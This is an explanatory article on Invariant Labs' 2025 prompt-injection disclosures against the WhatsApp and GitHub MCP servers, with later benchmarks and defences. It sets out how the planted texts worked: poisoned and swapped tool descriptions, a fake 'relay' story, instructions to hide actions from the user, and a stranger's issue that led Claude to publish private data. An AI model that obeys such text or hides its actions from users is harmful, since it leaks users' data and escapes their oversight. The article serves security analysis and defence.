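# Invariant Labs' 2025 disclosures of data leaks through the WhatsApp and GitHub MCP servers

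## AI agents, the Model Context Protocol and Invariant Labs

In April and May 2025 Invariant Labs, an AI security company in Zurich, published demonstrations in which AI agents leaked their users' private data. In one, an agent with access to WhatsApp sent a user's message history to a phone number standing in for an attacker's; in a variant, it leaked the user's contacts. In the other, an agent with access to GitHub, the site where programmers store and discuss code, copied details from a user's private repositories (project folders closed to the public) into a public one. The researchers planted text where the agent would read it, which led the agent to leak the data using permissions its user had already granted. They did not break WhatsApp's encryption or exploit a bug in GitHub's software.

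An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, often several in a row. A tool is a function that a program makes available to the model, such as searching a database or sending a message. Developers used to write a separate connector for every data source they wanted an AI application to reach. In November 2024, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that offered a common format for these connections. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) announced ready-made connectors for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other services.

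Such a connector is an MCP server, a program that offers an agent tools for one service. Despite the name, people usually install and run these servers on their own computers, as the developer Simon Willison points out in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (2025). The application in which the agent runs, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor, is the MCP client, as Willison and Invariant use the term. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* instead calls the application the "host" and uses "client" for a component inside it that maintains the connection to a single server.

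### One request, from the user to GitHub and back

The request that set off the attack in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) was about as harmless as a programmer asking Claude Desktop to show the open issues on their public GitHub project. An issue is a bug report or suggestion, and anyone with a GitHub account can file one on a public repository.

Some of the work happens before the programmer types anything. The client asks each connected server for its list of tools. Each entry has a name, a tool description (the text that tells the model what the tool does and how to use it) and a specification of the inputs the tool accepts. The client then merges the lists from all the servers into one registry for the model. After that:

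1. The client sends the model the programmer's sentence along with the tool definitions.
2. The model produces a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs: here, the tool for listing issues and the name of the repository. The model itself executes nothing, a point that Anthropic's *How tool use works* makes explicitly.
3. The client may show the programmer a confirmation dialog. It then passes the call to the GitHub MCP server.
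4. The server queries GitHub with the programmer's credentials, and GitHub returns the issues, in the words of whoever filed them.
5. The server hands this tool output to the client. The client adds it to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again.
6. The model either writes an answer or requests another tool, in which case the cycle resumes at step 2.

The cycle can run many times in response to the programmer's one sentence. After each call, the model uses everything now in the conversation to decide whether the task needs another tool and which one. The protocol is designed this way so that an agent can list the issues and then go on to fix them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the relevant part of the specification, calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own.

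### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

By step 6, the model has received text from at least three parties in a single sequence: the user, the people who wrote the servers' tool descriptions, and the strangers who filed the issues. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows how this works for Claude. Anthropic's interface for developers builds a system prompt, the block of standing instructions at the start of the conversation, and includes the tool definitions in it, along with the descriptions written by server authors. Tool outputs, such as a stranger's bug report, appear later in a labelled block inside a message with the user role, the same kind of message that carries the user's own request.

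The labels help because a model can learn in training to give more weight to the system prompt than to a block marked as a tool result. But the label is only more input, and a well-written text can overcome this learned tendency. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* compares the problem to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a form field and a careless program executes it. Programmers can prevent that by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never reads the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. They are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary prose, so nobody can simply switch that ability off for part of the text. Willison writes that models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens", tokens being the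 fragments of text that a model processes.

Prompt injection is text written to make a model depart from the instructions it is supposed to follow. In the indirect form, the attacker plants instructions in content that the model reads while working for someone else, who is usually the victim. Anthropic says such instructions can appear in email bodies, fetched web pages, text extracted from uploaded files and the results of tool calls.

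Tool descriptions also belong on that list. To control one, an attacker has to get the user to connect a malicious server, but the description can then be in front of the model from the start of every conversation, even if the model never calls the tool. The user may also never see it in full. In Invariant Labs' first post on the subject, *MCP Security Notification* (2025), Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer observed that models receive complete descriptions while users typically see simplified ones. Tool outputs are much easier to control, since the attacker only has to file an issue or send a message. But an output reaches the model only when the agent happens to fetch it, and the model may be less likely to follow instructions in it.

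Anthropic has since made that suspicion a stated aim. In its current guidance for developers, it writes that Claude treats the content of tool results as untrusted data, and warns that Claude may not follow a developer's own instructions if they arrive there. It also advises developers to limit Claude's access to sensitive data and actions, which suggests that the training does not always work.

### What access tokens and confirmation dialogs control

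The GitHub MCP server depends on an access token, a credential that lets a program act on a user's account within set permissions. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent can reach private repositories because the server works on the user's account. When a call arrives, GitHub checks that the token is valid and covers the requested action, but it cannot check whether the request began with the account's owner or with a stranger's bug report. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none.

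The token therefore limits the damage, whatever the model does. In the Hacker News thread *GitHub MCP exploited*, the commenter losvedir argued that anyone who gives a model a credential should assume that it may do everything the credential allows. GitHub issues fine-grained tokens that the owner can restrict to a single repository. An agent holding a token for only the public project could not have read the private ones. Invariant Labs objects that such permissions are often too rigid and limit what the agent can do. This is partly right, since an agent that moves between a user's projects needs a token that covers them, and most people would rather set up one broad token than several narrow ones. But that is an argument about convenience, and the narrow token still works when a task concerns only one repository.

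Confirmation dialogs are the other check, and they depend on the user's attention. Claude Desktop asks the user to approve individual tool calls by default, and Invariant described Cursor as doing the same in April 2025. Under the protocol's specification, there "SHOULD" always be a human able to refuse a call, and clients "SHOULD" display a tool's inputs before sending them, partly to prevent data leaks. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation and "MUST" a requirement. Willison urged developers in April 2025 to treat each "SHOULD" here as a "MUST", but the July 2026 version of the specification still uses "SHOULD".

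A user can also choose "always allow", after which the client runs calls without asking. Invariant wrote in May 2025 that many users already did so and had stopped watching what their agents did. It gave no figure, and DevClass reported this as the researchers' suspicion. The claim is plausible, because an agent working through a list of bugs may make dozens of calls, nearly all of them legitimate, and a person who has approved thirty in a row is unlikely to study the next one. DevClass calls this confirmation fatigue and adds that a confirmation prompt protects only a user who checks every detail of the action.

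Even an attentive user can miss a leak, because the confirmation dialog may not show a tool's full input. When Invariant tested Cursor for its first post, the dialog omitted the part of the input that contained the stolen data. Dialogs also don't show why the model is making a call, so a call to read a repository looks the same whether the user's request or a planted instruction led to it.

### Invariant Labs and what it was selling

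Invariant Labs spun off from ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025). Fischer was its chief executive and Beurer-Kellner its chief technology officer. Snyk (2025) also names the professors Martin Vechev and Florian Tramèr among Invariant's leaders. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer signed the April 2025 posts, and Beurer-Kellner wrote the GitHub post with Marco Milanta, a research engineer.

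The company sold protection against the attacks it was publicising. Two of its products matter here:

- **Guardrails** is a rule engine that sits between an agent and its tools and blocks calls that break a rule. One rule in the GitHub post stops an agent from touching more than one repository in a session.
- **MCP-scan** is a scanner that anyone could run with a single command. As Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) describes the first version, it found the MCP servers configured on a computer, fetched their tool descriptions and searched them for hidden instructions, partly by sending them to Invariant. It also stored a fingerprint of each description so that it could detect later changes.

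All the posts promote Invariant's products. The first ends by stressing the importance of relying on "extensive guardrailing" and names Invariant's software as an example. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) invites readers to sign up for Guardrails near the top and at the bottom. The GitHub post recommends both products as mitigations and offers companies a place in an early access programme.

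Invariant's commercial interest in security tools is a reason to read some of its claims more carefully than others. The demonstrations themselves are fairly credible, because Invariant printed the planted text for the WhatsApp attacks and linked to a full record of the agent's actions in the GitHub case, which outsiders could examine. Willison, who had no scanner to sell, was independently describing the same weakness. The claims about severity and remedy are less well supported. Invariant called its findings "critical" and wrote that many off-the-shelf detectors of prompt injection missed the GitHub attack, but it didn't give a detection rate or name the detectors, which were in effect competing products. The first version of its own scanner, MCP-scan, examined tool descriptions, so it would have missed an instruction arriving in a WhatsApp message or a GitHub issue. By the time of the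 GitHub post, Invariant had added a mode that monitors live traffic between agents and servers.

The disclosures and the business moved quickly, and close together:

- **1 April 2025:** Invariant publishes its first post, on "tool poisoning", the planting of instructions in a tool description.
- **7 April:** The WhatsApp post appears. On 9 April Invariant extends it with a second experiment, which needs no malicious server.
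- **11 April:** Invariant launches MCP-scan and cites both of the month's disclosures as the reason for it.
- **26 May:** The GitHub post introduces the term "toxic agent flow" for a harmful sequence of tool calls that an indirect prompt injection sets off.
- **24 June:** Snyk, a Boston company that sells security tools to software developers, announces that it has bought Invariant for an undisclosed price.
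- **29 July:** Invariant, by now part of Snyk, presents "toxic flow analysis", a method for finding such sequences before an attacker does.

When Snyk announced the purchase, it credited Invariant with discovering and naming "tool poisoning", so it was using the posts' terminology in its marketing. In August Snyk (2025) reported that the team had joined its research arm. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes adding an early version of toxic flow analysis directly to MCP-scan.

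MCP-scan kept its name for a while after the sale. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, still listed the project under Invariant's account in late January 2026, but had it under Snyk's by early April. The tool is now called Snyk Agent Scan, and its listing in the popular software installer Homebrew, *snyk-agent-scan*, gives "mcp-scan" as the former name. It now also inspects "skills", packaged instructions that extend what an agent can do, and security teams can run it in the background across a company's machines. The code remains open source. Invariant invited outside contributions in 2025, but Snyk no longer accepts them, and users need a Snyk account to run a scan. Snyk warns users that the scanner has to start a server installed on their machine to read its descriptions, so checking a suspicious server means running its code. It advises doing this inside a sandbox, an isolated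 environment where the code can do little harm.

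## The WhatsApp demonstrations of April 2025

The WhatsApp attack relied on a poisoned tool description and two other techniques, shadowing and the rug pull, that Invariant Labs had described in its post of 1 April 2025. In shadowing, a poisoned description from one server changes how the agent uses another server's tools. In a rug pull, a tool's description changes after the user has approved the tool.

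Invariant first tried tool poisoning on Cursor, with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The tool had an extra text input, and its description contained instructions for the agent to fill that input with the contents of two files. One was Cursor's list of MCP servers, which often contains credentials for them. The other was the user's private SSH key, a file programmers use to log in to other machines. The description also included a warning that the tool would otherwise fail, and an instruction to cover up the theft by explaining how addition works. The agent read the files and sent them to the malicious server.

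In a second test, Invariant also connected Cursor to a trusted email server. Most of the addition tool's description was now a set of instructions to send all email to one particular address, supposedly for technical reasons, and to name the real recipient in the body. The agent then sent the user's email to that address even when the user had specified someone else, and it did not have to call the addition tool for this to happen. It showed the change only in the inputs of the email tool call.

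### Experiment 1: a server the agent never calls

The next attack targeted whatsapp-mcp, an open-source server that the GitHub user lharries had published. According to Archestra's *WhatsApp MCP server*, a catalogue page that reproduces the server's documentation, the user links the server to a personal WhatsApp account by scanning a QR code. The server keeps a copy of the user's messages in a database on their computer, and the model receives only what the agent requests through the server's tools. These include tools to list chats and to read and send messages.

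Invariant assumed that the user had connected this server to an agent along with a second server, which an attacker controlled. The attack then ran as follows:

1. The user approves the attacker's tool, which offers a random fact of the day. Its description is harmless at this point.
2. When the attacker's server starts for the second time, it supplies a new description for the same tool. Some clients showed users the original description, but they didn't notify them of changes.
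3. In the course of some task, the agent lists the user's WhatsApp chats, and the result enters the conversation.
4. The user asks the agent to send someone a message. The new description tells the agent to address outgoing messages to a certain phone number, which it presents as a relay, and to attach the chat list so that the relay can verify the user's identity. It warns that messages will otherwise fail, and it tells the agent not to trouble the user with these details.
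5. The agent calls the trusted server's sending tool, with the attacker's number as the recipient and the chat data in the message.

The agent never calls the fact-of-the-day tool, so a log of its actions would show only calls to the trusted WhatsApp server. Invariant adds that an attacker could switch the tool's description for a short period or for selected users, which would make the attack harder to trace.

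Running the attacker's server in a sandbox would not have prevented the leak, because the server only supplied a tool description, as every MCP server does, and a sandbox would allow that. The agent leaked the messages through the WhatsApp server, which needs access to the user's messages to be useful.

Cursor asked the user to confirm the outgoing message, but the dialog didn't make the leak obvious. At a glance, the message looked like an ordinary short greeting to a phone number, and people who rely on their contact list rarely know numbers by heart.

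### Experiment 2: a message from a stranger

In the experiment that Invariant added on 9 April, the attacker only had to send a message to the victim's WhatsApp number. When the agent listed the victim's chats, the tool output included the message, and the agent followed its instructions. Willison asked in his post of the same day whether a message could do this, but he didn't test it.

The planted text contained much the same story about a relay, but the attack obtained less data. It exposed the phone numbers of people the user had recently been in touch with, but no chats. The sequence resembles what Invariant called a toxic agent flow seven weeks later.

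The text from the first experiment did not work when it arrived as a message. The researchers rewrote it to begin by imitating the end of an entry in the chat list, so that the rest looked less like a contact's message. They still found this injection slightly harder than the first. They suggested that models may have been trained to give tool outputs less authority than tool descriptions, and that outputs might be less prominent in the conversation.

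Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) later disputed the point about prominence. In *MCPTox*, a benchmark for tool poisoning, they argue that a tool output stands out because it is the newest text in the conversation, while a description is one of many. They took attack texts written for tool outputs and moved them into descriptions. On Qwen3-8B, a small open model, these succeeded 0.1% of the time with reasoning switched on, against 41.8% for texts written as descriptions. However, the moved texts never specified when the agent should act, which a description has to do because the model reads it before any particular tool call. Both teams may have found that an injection has to suit the place where it appears.

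The evidence that models rank their sources at all is better. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) tested ten models with identical instructions in different places. The models complied about 41% of the time when the instruction came through the tool channel. When it was in the system prompt, models built for agent work complied 49.7% of the time and general models 56.5%. This places tool descriptions below the system prompt, but it doesn't show whether tool outputs rank lower still.

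### What left the account

Invariant accurately describes the attack as "side-stepping" WhatsApp's encryption. End-to-end encryption protects messages traveling between devices. The WhatsApp MCP server acts as one of the user's devices, so it holds the messages in readable form, and the agent read them there. The agent then sent the stolen data to the attacker as a normal WhatsApp message, which was also end-to-end encrypted.

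The claim about how much data leaked is weaker. Invariant wrote that it could extract the user's "entire WhatsApp chat history when in context", but the planted text told the agent to attach the result of an earlier call to the list_chats tool. According to the server's documentation, this tool lists "available chats with metadata", and a separate tool retrieves messages.

Related software suggests what such a list contains. According to pkg.go.dev's *WhatsApp MCP Server* (2026), another WhatsApp server began as a fork (a modified copy) of the one Invariant attacked. Its chat-listing tool has the same name as the original's, and Glama's *list_chats* shows that it has options to limit the number of chats and include the last message of each. Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, lists a third product with nearly the same tools. By default, it returns 20 chats, each with its last message. Invariant's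 planted texts also suggest that the list includes last messages. The first contains a request for a list of "last messages", and the second imitates fields that describe the last message in a chat.

The first experiment therefore probably leaked a list of recent chats with the latest message in each. Even this is serious, because a latest message can easily contain a login code or a medical result. An attacker might have obtained much more by telling the agent to call the message-reading tool first, but Invariant doesn't report trying this.

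Invariant also doesn't report how many times it ran either experiment, how often the attack succeeded or which model Cursor was using. The screenshots are enough to show that the attack is possible, but not how likely it was to work.

### What the proposed remedies would stop

The 1 April post proposed three remedies. Clients should show users the full tool descriptions, including the parts meant for the model. They should pin each tool by storing a hash, or fingerprint, of its approved description and checking the description against it before use. They should also enforce stricter boundaries between servers, including controls on data passing between them. The table shows how each remedy applies to the attacks Invariant demonstrated.

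| Remedy | SSH keys via the addition tool | Redirected email | WhatsApp, experiment 1 | WhatsApp, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible descriptions | If the user reads them | If the user reads them | Only if the client shows the new version | No |
| Pinning by hash | No | No | Yes | No |
| Control of data passing between servers | Yes, if it covers local files | No | No | No |

Pinning takes little effort and reliably detects changes to a tool description, but it can't detect a description that was malicious from the start, because the hash will match every time. Data controls fail against the first WhatsApp experiment because the chat data both came from and left through the WhatsApp server, and only the instruction crossed from one server to another. A client could stop that by hiding each server's descriptions while the agent uses another server's tools, but it would lose much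 of the convenience of having one agent that combines them all.

None of the three would have stopped the second WhatsApp experiment, in which only the trusted server was connected and its descriptions never changed.

Willison singled out rug pulls as the part of the problem that client developers could fix, by alerting users whenever a tool's description changes. Many developers still don't send such alerts. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) examined twelve frameworks for building agents and found that none compares a tool's description with an earlier version. The finding doesn't cover finished applications such as Cursor.

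The same researchers tested automatic scanning, which doesn't depend on users reading descriptions. Their simple scanner looked for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they legitimately told the model to use a neighbouring tool. It missed attacks that were worded as policy statements, written in another language or delivered outside the description. More sophisticated scanners can also fail. In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write tool descriptions that get an agent to reveal its conversation without overt instructions, and found existing detectors insufficient against them.

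### How often newer models comply

MCPTox supplied some of the numbers that Invariant's posts lacked. Wang and colleagues built 1,348 test cases around the tools of 45 real MCP servers and ran them on 20 model configurations. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, with the highest rate, 72.8%, against OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in under 3% of cases.

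The most effective attacks in the benchmark let the agent make the call the user wanted but altered one of its inputs, such as the recipient of an email. Attacks of this type, which include Invariant's WhatsApp attack, succeeded 46.7% of the time on average. Attacks that made the agent call an unrelated tool succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user's request matched the poisoned tool's apparent purpose, and 26.7% when it didn't. Wang and colleagues think that altered inputs are harder for a model to notice because the call still fits the request.

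*When the Manual Lies* (2026) found even higher rates on models from 2024 and 2025, running each of 32 test cases five times. Attacks aimed at executing commands on the user's machine succeeded in 98% of runs on GPT-4o and 96% on Claude 4 Sonnet, but only 15% on Qwen3 32B. The agents nearly always completed the user's task as well, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

The strongest models of 2026 do much better. In July 2026 Shaikh and Montaruli ran their 45 scenarios on 18 models across the twelve frameworks, and the overall success rate was 22.9%. These are some of the results:

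| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Wang and colleagues had concluded that more capable models were often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The newer results contradict this for Anthropic's models but not for Mistral's, whose newer model complied twice as often as its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli attribute the differences mainly to how much each developer invests in alignment. The frameworks added little protection. Nine of the twelve had overall attack success rates between 23% and 26%, and the two that did notably better did so by accident. One, for example, refuses to load two tools with the same name.

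The low figures are less reassuring than they look. The scenarios come from published techniques, so the newer models may have been trained on similar attacks. Attackers who tailor their texts to a particular model, as Invariant did for its second experiment, could do better. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and then carried out the instruction anyway. However, the study usually counts an attack as successful if the agent made the harmful call. The researchers confirmed that the planted secret reached their server in only 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks, partly because many of the calls went to dummy tools that transmitted nothing.

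Much less is known about how common poisoned servers are outside the laboratory. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites a scan that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of a random sample of 83 servers. That is four or five servers, and some of them may have been false alarms, given how often Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner flagged harmless descriptions.

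### Microsoft's warning of June 2026

On 30 June 2026 Microsoft (2026) warned its business customers about the same technique and credited Invariant with disclosing it first. Its example is a finance department whose agent answers questions about suppliers. To check bank details, the agent uses an outside MCP server that the department approved without a separate security review. An update then changes the tool's description but not its name or visible summary. The new description contains an instruction for the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and include a summary of them in its next call, supposedly to help detect fraud. When an analyst asks a routine question, the agent gives a plausible answer, while the server passes the summary to an attacker.

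This attack combines a rug pull with the addition tool's method, in which the agent sends the data directly to the malicious server. It works when a changed tool description doesn't trigger a new approval, a gap Invariant had earlier proposed to close with pinning.

Microsoft writes that such techniques were "observed in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents". It gives no number of incidents and names no affected organisation, so the warning is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed. It advises reviewing changes to tool descriptions as strictly as changes to a system prompt, enabling only the tools an agent needs and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. It also recommends several of its own security products. Microsoft was less demanding about its own agent framework, AutoGen. It rejected Shaikh and Montaruli's report of a related weakness there because AutoGen's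 documentation describes MCP servers as trusted.

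## The GitHub demonstration and the notion of a toxic agent flow

In the attack that Invariant published on 26 May 2025, the agent used only GitHub's own MCP server, which worked as designed. The attack needed no malicious server or poisoned description. As in the second WhatsApp experiment, an outsider supplied a single piece of text, but this time the text led the agent to make several calls that the user's request didn't require.

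### From a public issue to a public pull request

Invariant Labs used a demonstration account with one public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private repositories that held personal projects and sensitive details about the user. The researchers then filed an issue on the Pacman repository, as any stranger could have.

The issue read like a suggestion from an admirer. It complained that the project's author was not well known and asked for a section about the author in the README, the introductory file visitors to a repository see first. It told the agent to gather material from the READMEs of all the author's repositories and to list those repositories. It also claimed that the author did not care about privacy. Unlike the WhatsApp texts, with their warnings about crashes and story about a relay, it looked like an ordinary request for work.

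According to the copy of the Invariant Labs post in the AI Incident Database, the user asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the issues in the Pacman repository and "address them". This meant acting on what strangers had written. Invariant writes that a request only to look at the open issues would also trigger the attack, but the run it documented used the broader wording. That wording makes Claude's mistake easier to understand, because editing a README in response to an issue is normal work. The mistake was to publish the owner's private information at the request of a stranger, who couldn't give permission for that.

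Claude read the issues and the private repositories, then opened a pull request on the public Pacman repository. The pull request included the name of a private project, Jupiter Star, along with the user's salary and their plan to move to South America. A pull request is a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject, but on a public repository, as heise online points out, everyone can read it before the owner decides. The data was therefore public as soon as Claude opened the pull request.

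Invariant doesn't report whether it left Claude Desktop's default approval prompts on. With the prompts on, a user who read them would have had at least two good chances to stop the attack, when the agent tried to open a private repository for a task about Pacman and when it tried to publish text containing a salary.

Later figures suggest that many users would have missed both. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic usage statistics in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced ones let the agent run without asking. Users who are asked often say yes. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a study Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their approval prompts and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic used the study to justify replacing such prompts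 with an automatic check, so it had an interest in a low refusal rate, but the rate is too low to dismiss for that reason.

Invariant's researchers attacked a demonstration account. The agent took nothing from the user's computer, and nobody stole the access token, since the agent could already use it. Several later accounts describe a different attack. Rewterz's *GitHub MCP Server Flaw Allowed Unauthorized Access to Private Repositories* blames a flaw in the server. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, present a hidden text that asks for login keys stored on the user's computer. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* (2025) includes the case in a series about "real incidents" in which hackers broke into companies. Invariant is partly responsible for Rewterz's error, because its post opened by announcing a "critical vulnerability" in GitHub's server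 and only further down explained that the server's code was not at fault.

### Defining a toxic agent flow

Invariant originally defined a toxic agent flow as the use of indirect prompt injection to trigger a malicious sequence of tool calls. An attacker's text has to reach the model while the agent is working for someone else, and the agent has to respond by making harmful tool calls that the user didn't ask for. A planted issue that the model ignores is only an attempted attack. An agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake hasn't produced a toxic flow either, because no attacker was involved.

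The company later used the term more loosely. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference*, the documentation for MCP-scan, defines a toxic flow as a threat that arises when an attacker could combine several individually harmless tools. By this definition, the flow exists before anyone attacks, so "possible flow" would be a clearer name. The documentation describes two kinds. A data leak flow requires a tool that returns untrusted content, a tool that reads private data and a tool that can send data to the attacker. A destructive flow requires only untrusted content and a tool that can do something irreversible, such as deleting a file or sending money.

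The GitHub attack was not tool poisoning, since every tool description was honest and the attacker controlled only some of the data that a tool returned. A toxic flow is more easily confused with the lethal trifecta, a phrase Willison was already using on the day Invariant Labs published its GitHub post. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) defines the trifecta as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally that could be used to steal data. An agent can meet these conditions for years without incident, whereas a toxic flow, in the original sense, is an event. The destructive kind of toxic flow also requires neither private data nor a way to send it out, so it can occur in an agent without the trifecta.

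Willison advises removing one of the three conditions, whereas a defence based on flows can leave all three in place and block only the dangerous sequences. This keeps the agent more useful but requires a program that can recognise those sequences.

The second WhatsApp experiment fits the definition, since the only server was trusted and the instructions arrived in a stranger's message. But the user had asked the agent to send a message, so the agent called the same tools it would have called anyway. The planted text changed only the message's recipient and contents. A monitor that checked only the order of the calls would not have detected the attack. "Malicious sequence" must therefore cover the inputs to each call as well as the tools called.

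The first WhatsApp experiment fits the one-sentence definition of a toxic agent flow, because a poisoned description is a form of indirect prompt injection and this one triggered a harmful call. But it does not fit the definition in the documentation, because the fact-of-the-day tool was not itself harmless. Invariant probably intends this narrower definition, since it contrasts the GitHub attack with tool poisoning.

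### Toxic flow analysis with five tools

Toxic flow analysis, as Invariant Labs (2025) presented it in July, first lists the agent's tools and labels each as an untrusted source, a source of private data, an outward channel or a combination of these. It then builds a graph of the orders in which the agent could call the tools, searches it for sequences that would leak data, and scores those sequences. According to Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025), AI classifiers help with the labelling.

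Suppose that a programmer's agent has these five tools:

| Tool | Untrusted source | Private data | Outward channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read public issues | Yes | No | No |
| Read private repositories | No | Yes | No |
| Open a public pull request | No | No | Yes |
| Read the email inbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| Convert currencies | No | No | No |

The inbox has two labels because strangers can write to it and it also contains the user's private correspondence. In the shortest dangerous sequence, therefore, the agent makes two calls, reading the inbox and then opening a pull request. Another sequence reproduces the GitHub attack, in which the agent reads the issues, then the private repositories, and then opens a pull request. The agent could also read the private repositories first, for a legitimate part of the task, and read the planted issue afterwards. The private data would already be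 in the conversation, so the attacker would only have to get the agent to publish it.

Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* proposes scoring each flow by the sensitivity of the data, the ease of exploitation, the breadth of access and the kind of destination. By those criteria, the route from the inbox should rank highest here, because anyone can send an email and an inbox often contains password resets. Snyk gives no formula for combining the factors, so two analysts could rank the same flows differently.

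Invariant argues that a proper check has to consider every combination of tools. Each additional tool doubles the number of combinations, because the agent either uses it or doesn't, so n tools have 2^n. The five tools above have 32, counting the case where the agent uses none, and ten of these include all three labels. With 20 tools there are 1,048,576 combinations, and many more sequences, because the agent can call the tools in different orders and repeat them.

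This growth is a good reason not to test an agent by hand, but a computer can do the analysis easily. A data leak flow needs at most three tools, one for each label, and 20 tools have only 1,350 combinations of three or fewer, which a computer can check instantly. The search is even simpler for a typical agent, because the model can call any tool after any other, so every tool in the graph connects to every other. A possible leak then exists whenever each label appears at least once, which is the same test as the lethal trifecta. The graph adds to that test when it shows the specific routes, or when a client already forbids some of them.

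In August 2025 Marina Simakov of the security company Zenity Labs showed that a planted ticket in Jira, a system for tracking work, could make Cursor leak credentials from the user's computer. Snyk Labs acknowledged that MCP-scan would have missed this attack because it examined only the servers that users had installed, and the attack used tools built into Cursor. Snyk then added an option to scan built-in tools too.

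The method also identifies possible leaks but gives little information about which are likely. Replacing a model that obeys most injections with one that resists them does not change the graph. Some warnings are also uninformative. As Willison observed, GitHub's server alone can read issues from strangers, read private repositories and open public pull requests, so it has the whole trifecta. A scanner would be right to flag every agent that uses this server with broad permissions, but a user who wants those features would learn only that they carry a risk.

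Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI*, an entry in the consultancy's regular review of technologies, described the method in November 2025 as promising but "still in its early stages". In April 2026 Thoughtworks strongly encouraged teams to use it and extended the advice to agent skills, where its staff had seen similar patterns, but kept the method in the "Assess" category.

### One repository per session

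Invariant also offered a rule that interrupts the GitHub attack while it is happening. The rule looks at pairs of calls to GitHub. If the second names a different repository from the first, or a different owner, it raises a violation. Here is how the rule applies to the attack:

| Call | Repository named | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List the issues, including the planted one | Pacman (public) | Allowed |
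| Find the user's other repositories | None | Depends on the calls covered |
| Read a private README | Jupiter Star (private) | Blocked |
| Open a pull request | Pacman (public) | Allowed, without the README's contents |

The rule can't prevent the injection, because the agent has to read the issues to do its job. But it stops the attack at the first attempt to open a private repository, so the salary and the relocation plans stay private. The names of the private repositories are less safe, because a call that searches all of a user's repositories doesn't name a specific one, and a comparison of names may not catch it. If the call goes through, the agent could still publish the list in its pull request, and the planted issue contained a request for such a list.

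Docker, whose software runs many MCP servers, implemented a version of the rule in a script that limits each session to the first repository the agent accesses. In Docker's published test, the script allowed a call to a public repository and blocked the next call, to a private one. Docker concluded that the script makes Invariant's attack "impossible", but the test consisted of two prepared calls, with no planted issue and no model choosing what to do next.

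The rule also blocks a lot of legitimate work. An agent couldn't update a shared library and then fix the projects that depend on it, or consult a private design document while answering a public bug report. It also couldn't compare two public repositories, where there is nothing private to leak. On Hacker News, Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs said people use broad tokens because they want general agents that they don't have to unlock one repository at a time, which is also an argument against his company's rule. The rule is still more convenient than a narrow token, because the user doesn't have to choose the repository in advance and can start a new session to work on another.

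Because the rule covers only calls to GitHub, an agent that also has an email tool could read a private repository and email its contents to an attacker. The rule also doesn't prevent leaks within a single repository, such as a private one that contains both customers' bug reports and confidential plans, if the agent has another way to send data out.

### How common the ingredients are

Zhao and colleagues surveyed tools that could take part in such attacks. They collected 1,360 MCP servers from three public directories, including only those that a user can start with a single standard command. The servers offered 12,230 tools. A language model read each tool's description and judged whether the tool could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out, and three human reviewers checked its judgments. This left 5,666 candidate tools. The researchers then had an agent in Cursor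 call each of these, using planted marker data where possible, to check whether it could do what its description suggested.

Zhao and colleagues confirmed 1,062 "exploitable" tools (8.7% of the total) across 370 servers (27.2%). They counted a tool if it had just one of the three capabilities, so a program that reads local files qualified even though it can't leak anything alone. Only two of the 1,360 servers had all three. The 27.2% therefore measures how common the individual capabilities are. How many users are exposed depends on which servers they combine, which the survey didn't measure.

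The count may be too low, because about 30% of the servers needed accounts that the researchers couldn't easily obtain, and others failed to run. The count also depends on how one applies the labels. The survey classified 18 of the 20 tools on a server for Gitee, a Chinese site similar to GitHub, as sources of outside text, and none as tools that read private data or send data out. The Gitee server may offer less than GitHub's, but Willison's reading of GitHub's server suggests another analyst might have given some of the Gitee tools more labels.

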